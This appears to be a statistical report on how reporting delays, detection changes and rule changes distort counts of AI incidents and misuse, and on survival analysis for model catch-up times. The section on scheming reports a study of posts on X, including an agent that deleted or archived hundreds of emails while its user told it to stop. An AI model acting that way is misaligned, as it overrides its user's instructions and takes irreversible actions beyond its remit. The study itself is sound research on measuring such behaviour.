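Johnson and colleagues build this test into their method by using the errors of past nowcasts to set the width of the intervals around new ones. On German data for COVID-19 hospital admissions, their 95% intervals contained the eventual count 96% of the time, and their 50% intervals 55% of the time. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* reports a stricter test. Independent teams published daily nowcasts from eight methods between November 2021 and April 2022. They had registered the study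 plan in advance and couldn't adjust their predictions once the final counts were known.

Old vintages can also supply the reporting triangle. New York's file for 21 July 2020 showed 9 cases with that day's date. The next day's file showed 65 for the same date, and the file after that showed 132. Harris subtracted each figure from the next to get 9 cases with no delay, 56 with a delay of one day and 67 with a delay of two. The AI Incident Database offers its complete contents for download, so anyone who saves regular copies could do the same.

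The AI Index's yearly chart has too few data points to support this correction. The upward revision of its 2023 count implies that a first count is about 83% complete, while the unrevised 2024 count implies that it is fully complete. The nowcast for 2025 is therefore 438 incidents based on 2023, or the 362 already published based on 2024.

### Self-driving cars as a test case

Abraham and colleagues asked whether statistics could turn the AIID's counts into a measure of risk. Their procedure first corrects recent months for reporting delay, then divides the counts by exposure, such as miles driven, and adjusts for media attention where that seems to matter. Finally, algorithms detect lasting changes in the series and classify each month into one of six phases, which range from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to a harm that is rare and under control.

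Abraham and colleagues tried the procedure on self-driving cars because California provides independent data to check it against. The AIID had 75 self-driving car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, described in 565 reports. The mean reporting delay was 170 days, but a few very slow reports account for much of that. They fitted a log-normal curve to the delays, in which the logarithms of the delays follow a bell curve with a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59. If the delays are in days, the median is e^2.84, or about 17 days.

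On the fitted curve, about 18% of delays are longer than six months, and 5% are longer than three years. Yet the researchers corrected only the last six months of counts, because 95% of the delays they observed were shorter than that. If the fitted curve is right, the correction doesn't go back far enough, and counts from seven or eight months back are still noticeably incomplete. The researchers also excluded delays of more than five years as invalid, a limit very close to the one that had flattened the CDC's AIDS curve.

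California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies that test self-driving cars to report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Companies that don't comply face penalties, so these figures don't depend on whether journalists cover a crash. The DMV recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the AIID recorded at most four incidents.

The two series barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.12 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship). If reporting delay were the main problem, shifting one series by a few months should have lined them up. The best shift, of two months, raised the correlation only to 0.20, and no shift of up to six months gave a statistically significant result. When the researchers classified each series into phases separately, the two agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

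Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023 after one of them struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. In the DMV's records, collisions involving its cars fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, the average level of self-driving incidents was somewhat higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The change was not statistically significant, but Abraham and colleagues attribute it to the surge in media coverage. A nowcast would still have moved in the wrong direction, because it only predicts what the AIID will eventually contain.

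The comparison makes the AIID look worse than it should, because the database includes incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, which the DMV's testing programme doesn't cover. The paper also reports 85 months of overlap between January 2019 and February 2025, but that period has only 74. Neither problem seems large enough to explain such weak agreement.

From December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage data, the AIID listed 39 incidents and autonomous vehicles drove 23.4 million miles in California, a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate appeared to fall, but chance could easily explain the decline (p = 0.27). Abraham and colleagues suggest that growing use, rather than growing danger, explains the volume of incidents. That is plausible, but these data can't confirm it because there are only 39 incidents, and they come from several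 places while the mileage covers one state.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that their procedure and others that rely only on a model are inadequate for determining risk, because a count alone can't separate use, danger and reporting. They propose that panels of experts interpret the data instead, much as public health officials declare the phase of an epidemic from imperfect figures.

To show how this might work, they read the self-driving reports with California's history in mind. They set aside the Tesla incidents because a human was supervising, and picked out Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. They avoided using companies' mileage and safety reports, but they already knew the industry's history and had charted the DMV's collisions, so the exercise illustrates their proposal without testing it. It also identifies changes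 in how much the cars drove, as they acknowledge, and gives little evidence of whether each mile became safer.

### Deepfakes, with nothing to check against

Nobody is required to report deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues had no independent record for their second case. Their delay correction looks simpler here. Among incidents since 2021, the mean delay was 17 days, and 97.7% of reports appeared within four months. They therefore corrected only the last four months of the series, which ended in September 2025, and multiplied the newest month's count by at most five. This limit keeps one or two early reports from producing absurd estimates, but it assumes that at least 20% of reports have arrived. If only 10% had, the corrected count would be half of what it should be.

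The adjusted rise in March 2022 comes from a regression on these corrected counts:

ln μ(t) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃M(t) + ln E(t)

Here μ(t) is the expected number of incidents in month t, M(t) is the volume of Google searches for "deepfake", and E(t) is the exposure index. The index adds up the eight deepfake tools' GitHub stars, halving each star's weight every 24 months. When searches rose by one standard deviation, the expected number of incidents rose by 88%, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect (p = 0.12). The coefficient b₂ was positive, which suggests accelerating growth beyond what exposure and searches explain, although the evidence is borderline (p = 0.055).

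The researchers then compared the actual number of incidents with the model's predicted number and looked for lasting step changes in the difference. Because the model's time terms had already accounted for smooth growth, this difference can stay flat while incidents accelerate. The flat stretch after March 2022 is therefore poor evidence that growth had stopped.

The date of the step is also less certain than its existence. When the researchers reran the analysis as a check, the same 24-month setting put the main break in September 2021, while settings of 6 and 12 months put it in February 2022. The paper links the March 2022 step to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but its appendix credits Roop with a viral surge in 2023.

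The trend in the last months of the series depends heavily on the choice of exposure measure. From February to September 2025, there were 13.2 incidents a month, about twice the rate of the previous two years, but the adjusted level fell almost to its historical average because the tools had become so much more popular. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky relative to use or the popularity index had simply grown faster than the incidents. Half of those eight months also needed a delay correction. Three forecasting models fitted to the corrected counts projected 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year, a range from a steep fall to further growth.

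### When the pace of reporting changes

All these corrections assume that past delays are a good guide to current ones, but delays often change. The median delay for AIDS reports lengthened by 0.6 months in less than a year. New York's COVID-19 delays grew from March to June 2020 and then shrank. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 often took years to come to light, while later ones usually took a day.

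Growing press attention can make a steady series look like a surge. Suppose journalists in the invented example start covering incidents faster, so that 60 of the last quarter's 100 incidents enter the database immediately instead of 40. An analyst who still divides by 0.40 will get a nowcast of 150, even though there were still 100 incidents and they were only reported sooner.

A search for old cases distorts the estimates in a more complicated way. Suppose that in the last quarter of 2025 the database's editors search past coverage and find twice as many late cases as usual for each of the three earlier quarters. The extra cases are incidents that would otherwise never have entered the database. The chain ladder method treats them as evidence that late reports are more common than previously estimated, and projects just as many for the newer quarters.

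| Quarter of event | Count without the search | Count after the search | Nowcast after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 100 | 115 | 115 |
| April to June | 85 | 100 | 135 |
| July to September | 70 | 100 | 179 |
| October to December | 40 | 40 | 143 |

The nowcast now rises by more than half between the first quarter and the third, although incidents were steady all year. A longer history would reduce the error, because the search would affect a smaller share of the data. But the AIID's editors do carry out such searches, as they did for Kosovo in 2026, and the analyst may not know when.

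The AIID's delays seem much longer than the deepfake delays, judging by its recent entries. Of the 144 dated incidents that editors added between May and July 2026, 53 had happened in 2025 or earlier. So at least 37% of the added incidents were four months old or more, whereas only 2.3% of delays exceed four months in the distribution that Abraham and colleagues used for deepfakes. The two groups cover different harms, and searches for old cases added to the 2026 total. The deepfake delays also end with the first press report and leave out the time editors take to add an incident, which is probably the more important difference.

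Analysts can let the delay distribution change over time. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) fits its model only to recent days, and *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* (Günther, Bender and colleagues, 2020) lets delays vary with the date and the day of the week. McGough and colleagues simulated an outbreak in which reporting sped up as cases rose, much as press attention might speed up AI reports, and their model performed fairly well.

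However, short windows leave less data to learn from. When Johnson and colleagues halved the amount of past data in their German test, the error score got 8% worse, and when they doubled it, the score improved by 6%. A short window would probably reduce accuracy more for an AI harm with only a few incidents a month.

Applying a larger group's delays to a smaller one is also risky. Reports on German children under five arrived faster than reports on adults, and using the national delays for these children more than doubled the error. Mean delays in the AIID differ far more, at 170 days for self-driving cars and 17 for recent deepfakes, so one correction for the whole database would fit neither group. If editors marked the entries that come from special searches, analysts could leave them out when estimating delays.

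### Events that nobody reports

The chain ladder method sets G(d) to 100% at the longest delay, so G(d) measures the share of eventually reported incidents that have been reported so far. Eventually reported incidents may be a small part of all incidents. If 500 incidents happen every quarter and the press covers 100 of them, a perfect nowcast will give 100. If coverage then improves so that 150 of the 500 eventually enter the database, a perfect nowcast will show 50% growth with no change in harm.

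Epidemiologists also can't recover cases that are never reported by correcting for reporting delays. Harris cites evidence that up to 75% of infections during the Omicron wave of COVID-19 never entered health authorities' records, partly because people tested themselves at home. *Aids Forecasting*, a review by the US General Accounting Office, explains that official counts usually understate a disease because they depend on doctors to report the cases they diagnose.

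To estimate the unreported share, researchers need a second source independent of the first, such as California's collision reports, which don't depend on the press. Abraham and colleagues recommend that governments require more incident reporting, with deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days depending on severity. This would shorten delays and reveal some missing cases, but it would work better for companies with permits and known fleets than for anonymous people making deepfakes.

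## Are reports of AI misuse rising because misuse is rising?

Misuse of AI is probably rising, but reports of it can rise for other reasons, and in the best-known case they did. Companies file many of these reports directly with an authority, so the totals depend on a few large companies and the rules they follow, whereas totals in news-based incident databases depend on press coverage. One company that starts scanning a new kind of file can multiply a national total within months.

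### A million reports from one company

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is a nonprofit that the US Congress established to collect tips about child sexual abuse. American technology companies must report suspected abuse material to its CyberTipline when they learn of it. NCMEC has tracked reports connected with generative AI since January 2023. In the spring of 2026, NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* listed 4,700 such reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025, an apparent 14-fold increase in one year and 22-fold in the next.

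The public first heard of the surge in July 2025, when the *New York Times* reported 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, under a headline saying that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet. According to Pfefferkorn's January 2026 *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, other news outlets repeated the claim, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material had proliferated. Yet 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon and 75,000 from OpenAI, leaving about 30,000 from everyone else.

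Nobody outside Amazon, except perhaps NCMEC, knew what those 380,000 reports contained until Bloomberg investigated. According to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, The Star's reprint of Bloomberg's article, Amazon had been scanning data gathered to train AI models. It compared each file's hash, a digital fingerprint, with the hashes of known abuse images, then removed and reported any matches. None of its reports concerned AI-generated material, so at least 78% of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 did not involve AI-generated images.

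Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, put much of the blame on NCMEC's reporting form, which had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". According to NCMEC's documentation, ticking it means that someone believes AI made the file. Companies also ticked it for known images in training data, for typed requests, and for users who uploaded a known image with a prompt. NCMEC had known about the ambiguity for about a year. It replied that companies choose how much detail to give, and that Amazon's reports had left out even the file and its hash. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that it wouldn't have enough information to make the reports actionable.

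The reports were even less informative than Bloomberg had found. Amazon had deliberately set its software to accept loose matches, and staff later checked the results. Amazon says in its transparency report for 2025 that 4,376 of 1,098,047 training-data reports were of confirmed abuse material. It retracted the other 1,093,671, or 99.6%.

### The growth without Amazon

Amazon filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and everyone else filed about 400,000. The 2024 total was 67,000, and Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI unit filed 30,759 reports that year. If all of those counted as AI-related, everyone else filed about 36,000 in 2024, and growth without Amazon was elevenfold. Removing Amazon from 2025 alone makes the growth sixfold, because the 2024 total still includes Amazon's reports.

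| Calculation | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | 67,000 | 1.5 million | 22 times |
| Amazon removed from 2025 only | 67,000 | 400,000 | 6 times |
| Amazon's AI unit removed from both years | 36,000 | 400,000 | 11 times |

By August 2026, NCMEC had revised its page to give "more than 400,000" for 2025 and no longer mentioned the 1.5 million, but it still gave 67,000 for 2024. A chart of the current figures would therefore show the sixfold rise, which probably understates the growth in other companies' reports.

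Some of the 14-fold rise from 2023 to 2024 must come from comparing part of a year with a full year. NCMEC added the option to flag files as AI-generated only in October 2023, so companies could use it for at most three months of that year.

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) sorted the reports that didn't come from Amazon by what they described.

| What the report described | Reports in 2025 |
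|---|---|
| A user applying AI tools to an abuse file without a text prompt | Over 145,000 |
| A user uploading an image and a prompt to try to generate abuse material | Over 30,000 |
| Abuse material in training data | Over 12,000 |
| A user generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | Over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | Over 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell | Over 133,000 |

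These categories add up to about 330,000, which is 70,000 short of the total. The August version of NCMEC's page lists more than 200,000 in the last category, which closes the gap. For half of the remaining reports, nobody can tell how AI was involved.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* combines three of the categories into 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made abuse material. Four-fifths of these are reports of users uploading existing files to AI tools without a prompt. These uploads are serious crimes, but a rise in them is not a rise in new synthetic images. NCMEC gives the categories for 2025 alone, so their growth rates can't be calculated.

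Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase and that there were few reports of AI-made material. The 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing it are consistent with that, but the 30,000 attempts to generate it make the conclusion look too strong. Companies also miss a lot of synthetic material. They flagged about 11,000 reported files as AI-generated from 2023 to 2025, while NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000. So the checkbox produced far too many AI reports from Amazon and far too few from other companies. A yearly count of the files that NCMEC's staff labelled would show the trend better, although it would still depend on what companies report.

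Other evidence suggests that some of the growth is real. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with AI-made material in 2024 and 2025. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that runs a separate hotline for abuse images, has also recorded increases. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* cites a 14% rise in the charity's reports for the first half of 2025, while Fortune (2026) covered a 260-fold increase. These figures differ so much that they must count different things or cover different periods.

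### More users, more uploads and more reviewers

OpenAI filed about 70% of the non-Amazon AI-related reports in early 2025, so changes at OpenAI could greatly affect the non-Amazon total. Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* gives OpenAI's figures for the first halves of 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives those for 2026.

| First half of | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
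|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reports grew 79-fold, but the number of pieces of content reported grew only 23-fold. OpenAI went from filing several pieces in each report to filing roughly one, which by itself more than tripled the growth in reports. The number of reports also isn't the number of offenders. OpenAI says in its account of the first half of 2025 that it may file several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that the total includes supplements to earlier reports.

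Some of the 23-fold rise in content comes from growth in use. ChatGPT had four times as many weekly users as a year earlier, according to the *Wired* version of the article (2025), so the rise per user was almost sixfold. OpenAI attributes the surge to user growth, to more products that accept image uploads, and to its investment in reviewing and acting on reports. Uploads gave offenders more opportunities to misuse ChatGPT, so part of their effect is a real increase in misuse. Additional reviewers only reveal misuse that was already happening. OpenAI's published totals don't separate increased misuse from increased detection.

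Growth then slowed to 1.7-fold between 2025 and 2026. Another 23-fold rise would have meant about 1.7 million pieces in early 2026, 14 times the actual number. New upload features and a larger review team would each cause fast growth as they took effect and slower growth afterwards.

### Anthropic's banned accounts

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes the number of accounts it bans in each six-month period. The number rose from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024, the first period reported (Anthropic, 2025), to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

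| Half-year | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans fell by 37% and then rose more than 16-fold within a year. Misuse is unlikely to have followed the same path. The stated grounds for a ban also changed. Anthropic's August 2025 report listed only breaches of the usage policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. The January 2026 report added breaches of the terms of service and of the policy on supported regions. Someone who uses Claude for ordinary office work from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it can now be counted in the same total as someone who uses it to write malware.

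One offender can also account for many bans. In its post on distillation attacks, in which rivals copy a model by collecting its answers, Anthropic describes resellers that spread their traffic across networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that is banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts. A campaign against such resellers could produce far more bans than there are offenders.

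The success rate of appeals more than tripled in early 2026. Anthropic may have judged appeals more generously, but the simpler explanation is that faster enforcement caught more innocent users. The count will shift again in the second half of 2026 because Anthropic introduced a usage policy in October that targets people who repeatedly abuse Claude itself (Kimmins 2026, *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*).

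Anthropic's child-safety figures allow a better comparison because the latest ones are split by detection method. The company reported 421 pieces of content to NCMEC in late 2024, 613 in early 2025 and 5,005 in late 2025, then 15,079 reports in early 2026. In the second half of 2025, it began to mention classifiers, which can recognise abuse images that nobody has catalogued, alongside hash matching, which it had used from the start. In early 2026, the classifier for new material produced only 2,018 reports, while hash matching produced 12,614. Most of the growth must therefore have causes other than the new classifier, such as more users, more uploads or longer lists of known images to match against.

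EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The same share for 2025, measured under the same rules, would be better evidence of the trend in misuse than the eightfold rise in the number of bans.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use. The incident index averages four series: AI Incident Database entries about generative AI, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI and disclosures by Anthropic. By 2025 it had risen to 3.8 times its 2023 level, while the use index had risen to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use appeared to fall by 80%. When the incident index included only the company disclosures, it rose to 146 times its 2023 level. The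 companies have few figures for 2023, and a series that begins near zero will show enormous growth with almost any later count.

A policy change could also have distorted the index. More than 80% of the moderation measures that OpenAI took on its own initiative in 2024 came from a single bulk action, in which it removed shared links after discontinuing a feature. Trout and colleagues excluded these measures from the index. If they had included them, misuse would have appeared to fall sharply in 2025.

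### Counting apparent scheming on X

AI systems can also act against their users' wishes without anyone intending misuse. Researchers call it scheming when a system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users don't share. In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for signs of scheming in posts on X.

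The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. They found 3.39 million posts from between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored 5 or more and merged duplicates, leaving 698 incidents. In one, an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop.

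Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. People were also posting more about the subject, so the researchers compared this with the number of posts that passed the first screening, which rose 1.7-fold. Incidents per screened post rose 2.9-fold. General complaints about AI rose 1.3-fold.

This adjustment rules out more chatter about scheming as the cause of the whole rise. It doesn't account for how many people use AI agents, which, unlike simple chatbots, can delete files and send emails. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, came out in November 2025, and several more capable coding models followed. If the number of agent sessions had grown 4.9 times and misbehaviour per session had stayed the same, the data would look the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they have no count of sessions, and they list wider use, more capable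 models, changes in reporting and changes in the models' propensities as possible causes.

The count depends partly on how people post because of the scoring threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest qualifying score. A post with incomplete evidence or unclear context scores 4, so if users learned to share fuller screenshots, many more posts would qualify without any change in how AI systems behaved. The scoring itself didn't change over time, though, because the researchers used the same model and instructions for every month. In a test on 52 posts, the model agreed with the human reviewers' consensus slightly better than the two reviewers agreed with each other.

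Later counts from the same project look less like acceleration. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2026) gives 306 incidents for July 2026, 94% more than in June, which implies about 158 for June. July's total works out to 9.9 incidents a day, compared with 10 a day in the month to 12 March. If the researchers still count in the same way, the near-doubling was a recovery from a dip, with no net growth in over four months. The OECD's automated news monitor lists the story as a separate incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), so a report of one project's total added an entry to the OECD's own data.

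### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

There is good evidence that cyberattacks increased in autumn 2026, but it is less certain how much of the increase to attribute to AI. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (under 7 a day), according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

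Gradual changes in reporting habits could hardly explain why Japan's count rose more than sevenfold in half a year. The number of reports may still exceed the number of attacks, because a breach at one shared supplier can lead many of its clients to file separate reports.

Japan's figure covers all breaches by unauthorised access. Many are thought to involve AI, but the figure doesn't count those separately. The British agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. That makes AI's share hard to measure, because an intrusion may look the same to the victim whether a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent carried it out. Investigators who have read about AI-assisted attacks will also look harder for signs of AI. Records from the companies that run the models could help, but they don't cover attackers who run open models on their own computers.

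### When the reporting rules change

A new legal duty to report can suddenly raise the number of reports. The REPORT Act, which Congress passed in 2024, requires online platforms to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, as they already had to do for abuse images. Platforms filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, more than 12 times as many. NCMEC attributes the jump directly to the law and regards the new level as more realistic. The later count is therefore closer to the true number of cases, but the increase doesn't measure how much trafficking grew.

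Changes to reporting rules can also lower a count. In June 2025 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, relaxed its crash-reporting order for automated vehicles, so companies no longer have to report some minor crashes. A fall in reported crashes after that month wouldn't show that the vehicles had become safer.

A narrower rule is easier to correct for than a wider one. If the old records describe each crash in enough detail, an analyst can delete the crashes that the new rule wouldn't cover and compare the rest with the new ones. When a rule widens, as it did for trafficking, the analyst can't make a similar correction because the additional cases from earlier years were never collected.

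New rules for AI developers will soon create steps of this kind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report critical safety incidents. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Any chart of these reports will start from zero in the month a law takes effect. A chart that combines the two states will also count some incidents twice, because a developer may have to report the same incident to both.

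Deadlines also affect when reports arrive. Suppose developers have 10 incidents a month and always report them on the last permitted day. If a state cuts its deadline from 15 days to 3, it will receive about 14 reports in the first month under the new rule: 5 for incidents from the previous month and 9 for incidents from that month. The next month, the count will return to 10. Charting incidents by the date they happened removes this temporary increase.

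### Constant reporters and overlap periods

A constant-reporter panel includes only organisations that reported throughout the period. Suppose two platforms file 1,000 and 500 reports in one year, then 1,100 and 550 in the next, when a third platform joins with 20,000. Total reports grow more than 14-fold, but reports from the panel grow by only 10%.

Five companies filed more than 75% of all CyberTipline reports in 2025, so a panel of a few companies would cover most reports. A panel of two AI developers is already possible. OpenAI and Anthropic together reported about 75,000 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 141,000 a year later, 1.9 times as many, although Anthropic's latest figure counts reports instead of pieces of content.

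A panel keeps the list of reporters constant, but their practices can still change. Amazon's AI unit filed reports in both 2024 and 2025, so it would have qualified for a panel covering those years and made the trend misleading. Analysts therefore need to hold the detection method constant too, for instance by counting only hash matches, and to check for changes in matching thresholds. Panels also exclude new platforms, so if offenders move to a new image generator with weak safeguards, the panel will omit the fastest growth in misuse.

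When reporting rules or forms change, an overlap period can keep the counts comparable. The organisation collects data under both systems for some months, then uses the ratio between the two counts to convert new figures to the old scale. Suppose the old form records 200 cases during the overlap and the new one records 500. The new form captures 2.5 times as many, so a later count of 750 corresponds to 300 on the old scale, a rise of 50%. Comparing 750 directly with 200 would give a rise of 275%. The conversion works only while the ratio stays stable, and it may change if reporters need time to learn the new form.

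NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was in the early stages of a multi-year overhaul of its reporting system, which will allow clearer and more detailed reports. If it kept the old "Generative AI" checkbox next to the new fields for a year, analysts could find out what companies had meant by ticking it.

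## How does survival analysis treat events that have not happened yet?

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies waiting times, keeps unfinished cases in the data and counts each one for as long as researchers have observed it. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live when many of them are still alive. It can also be used to estimate how long an open-weight model takes to match a leading closed one, which people usually estimate with a simple average. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the model, while closed models are available only as a service.

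The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the gap as preparation time, in which cyber defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. An average that leaves out slow catch-ups underestimates this time.

### Six models, three of them unmatched

Suppose evaluators follow six closed models. Open models matched three of them after 3, 4 and 6 months. The other three came out 2, 5 and 7 months ago and are still unmatched. The median of the completed waits is 4 months, but two of the unmatched models have already been out longer than that.

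The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which dates from 1958, uses all six:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every time up to t at which a match happened

Here S(t) is the estimated share of closed models still unmatched t months after release. At each match time, d is the number of models matched, and n is the number that were unmatched and still under observation just before that time.

| Months since release | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
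|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The model with 2 months of follow-up drops out before the first match, so n starts at 5. The model with 5 months counts at months 3 and 4 but not at month 6. The curve first falls to half or below at 6 months, so the median is 6 months instead of 4.

Six models are too few for much precision. The last value, 0.30, has a standard error of about 0.24. The curve stops at 7 months, and the data don't show how long the remaining 30% will take, so the analyst can't calculate an ordinary mean. A common substitute is the restricted mean, the area under the curve up to a chosen limit. Up to 7 months, it is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3 = 5.3 months.

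Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) applied survival analysis to AI agents in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and stop, or hold out for a larger one. The agent took the small reward in 14,025 of 84,540 runs, and they treated the rest as right-censored at step 20. The restricted mean was 16.47 steps. They also report a median of 17 steps, but this can't be a Kaplan–Meier median, because the agent was still holding out at the end of more than 80% of runs, so the survival curve never fell to 50%.

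### When the unfinished cases are different

Kaplan–Meier estimation assumes independent censoring. Among models still unmatched at 5 months, those whose follow-up ends then must be as likely to be matched later as those that evaluators keep tracking. This assumption holds in the agent experiment because every run ends at the same step, whatever the agent is doing, but it is less certain to hold for open models.

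The assumption can fail if evaluators drop a closed model because no open developer seems close to matching it. The slowest cases then leave the data early, and the curve falls too quickly. The assumption can also fail if catching up has become harder or easier over time, because the newest closed models have the shortest follow-up and are pooled with older ones. Separate curves for each release year avoid this problem, although the newest year's curve will be short.

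An analyst can check how much the assumption affects the answer by trying the two extremes. If open models had matched each of the three censored models immediately after its follow-up ended, 17% of the six models would have remained unmatched after 6 months. If open models never matched them, 50% would have remained unmatched. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 30% lies between these, and the median time to a match could be anything from 4 to 6 months.

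Survival analysis can't account for unfinished cases if they are filtered out first. The Linux study by Przymus and colleagues may have filtered them out, because it excludes cases missing the date a flaw was introduced or the date it was fixed, and an unfixed flaw has no fix date. This exclusion reduced about 45,900 pairs of a flaw and a kernel version to 32,857.

### Models that enter the data late

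Left-truncation changes n. Suppose the evaluators started tracking only when two of the six models, the one matched after 6 months and the one unmatched after 7, were already 5 months old. Like the residents of Channing House, these two are in the data only because they lasted long enough to enter it.

The remedy, delayed entry, is to count a case in n only from the age at which observation began. The two late arrivals then don't count at months 3 and 4:

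| Months since release | n with delayed entry | S(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.17 |

The median falls from 6 months to 4. Ignoring the late start would have made open models look slower than they are.

### Lists that contain only finished cases

A list of successful catch-ups is right-truncated, but the analyst can still allow for the fact that a model released 4 months ago could only have joined the list with a wait of 4 months or less. If f(x) is the probability density of a wait of x months and F(w) is the probability that a wait lasts no more than w months, a completed case with a wait of x and follow-up of w contributes

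f(x) / F(w)

to the likelihood. The analyst multiplies these terms together and looks for the distribution that makes the product largest. This is a conditional likelihood, since each wait counts only in comparison with the waits that could have been on the list.

In the late 1980s, Lagakos and colleagues, and then Kalbfleisch and Lawless, developed ways of doing this without assuming a particular curve. They wanted to estimate the incubation period of AIDS from patients who had already fallen ill. Their approach runs time backwards. On a reversed clock, a case with a follow-up of 10 months enters at 10 and has its event at, say, 6. Right-truncation has become delayed entry, so a calculation much like Kaplan–Meier works again:

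F(x) = product of (1 − d/m) over every observed wait y longer than x

Here d is the number of cases with a wait of exactly y, and m is the number with a wait of at most y and a follow-up of at least y.

If the three matched models, with waits of 3, 4 and 6 months, came out 4, 10 and 10 months ago, only the last two could have had an observed wait of 6 months. One of them did, so we estimate that half of all waits are shorter than 6 months. Of the two models with waits of 4 months or less, both came out long enough ago to have had an observed wait of 4 months, and one did. We therefore estimate that half of the waits below 6 months, or a quarter of all waits, are shorter than 4 months. The estimated distribution is 25% at 3 months, 25% at 4 and 50% at 6, with a mean of 4.75 months, compared with a simple average of 4.33.

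The correction moves the estimate in the right direction but can't remove all of the bias. It sets F to 100% at the longest wait on the list, which assumes that every model is matched within 6 months. The six-model data imply that 30% are still unmatched at that point. As with the invented catalogue of exploited flaws, this share can't be estimated from the finished cases alone.

Assuming a particular distribution for the waits is of limited help. The table shows what an analyst would see if every closed model had been out for exactly 12 months and the waits followed an exponential distribution, in which the chance of a match in the next month never changes.

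| True mean wait | Matched within 12 months | Average wait among those matched |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 78% | 4.6 months |
| 12 months | 63% | 5.0 months |
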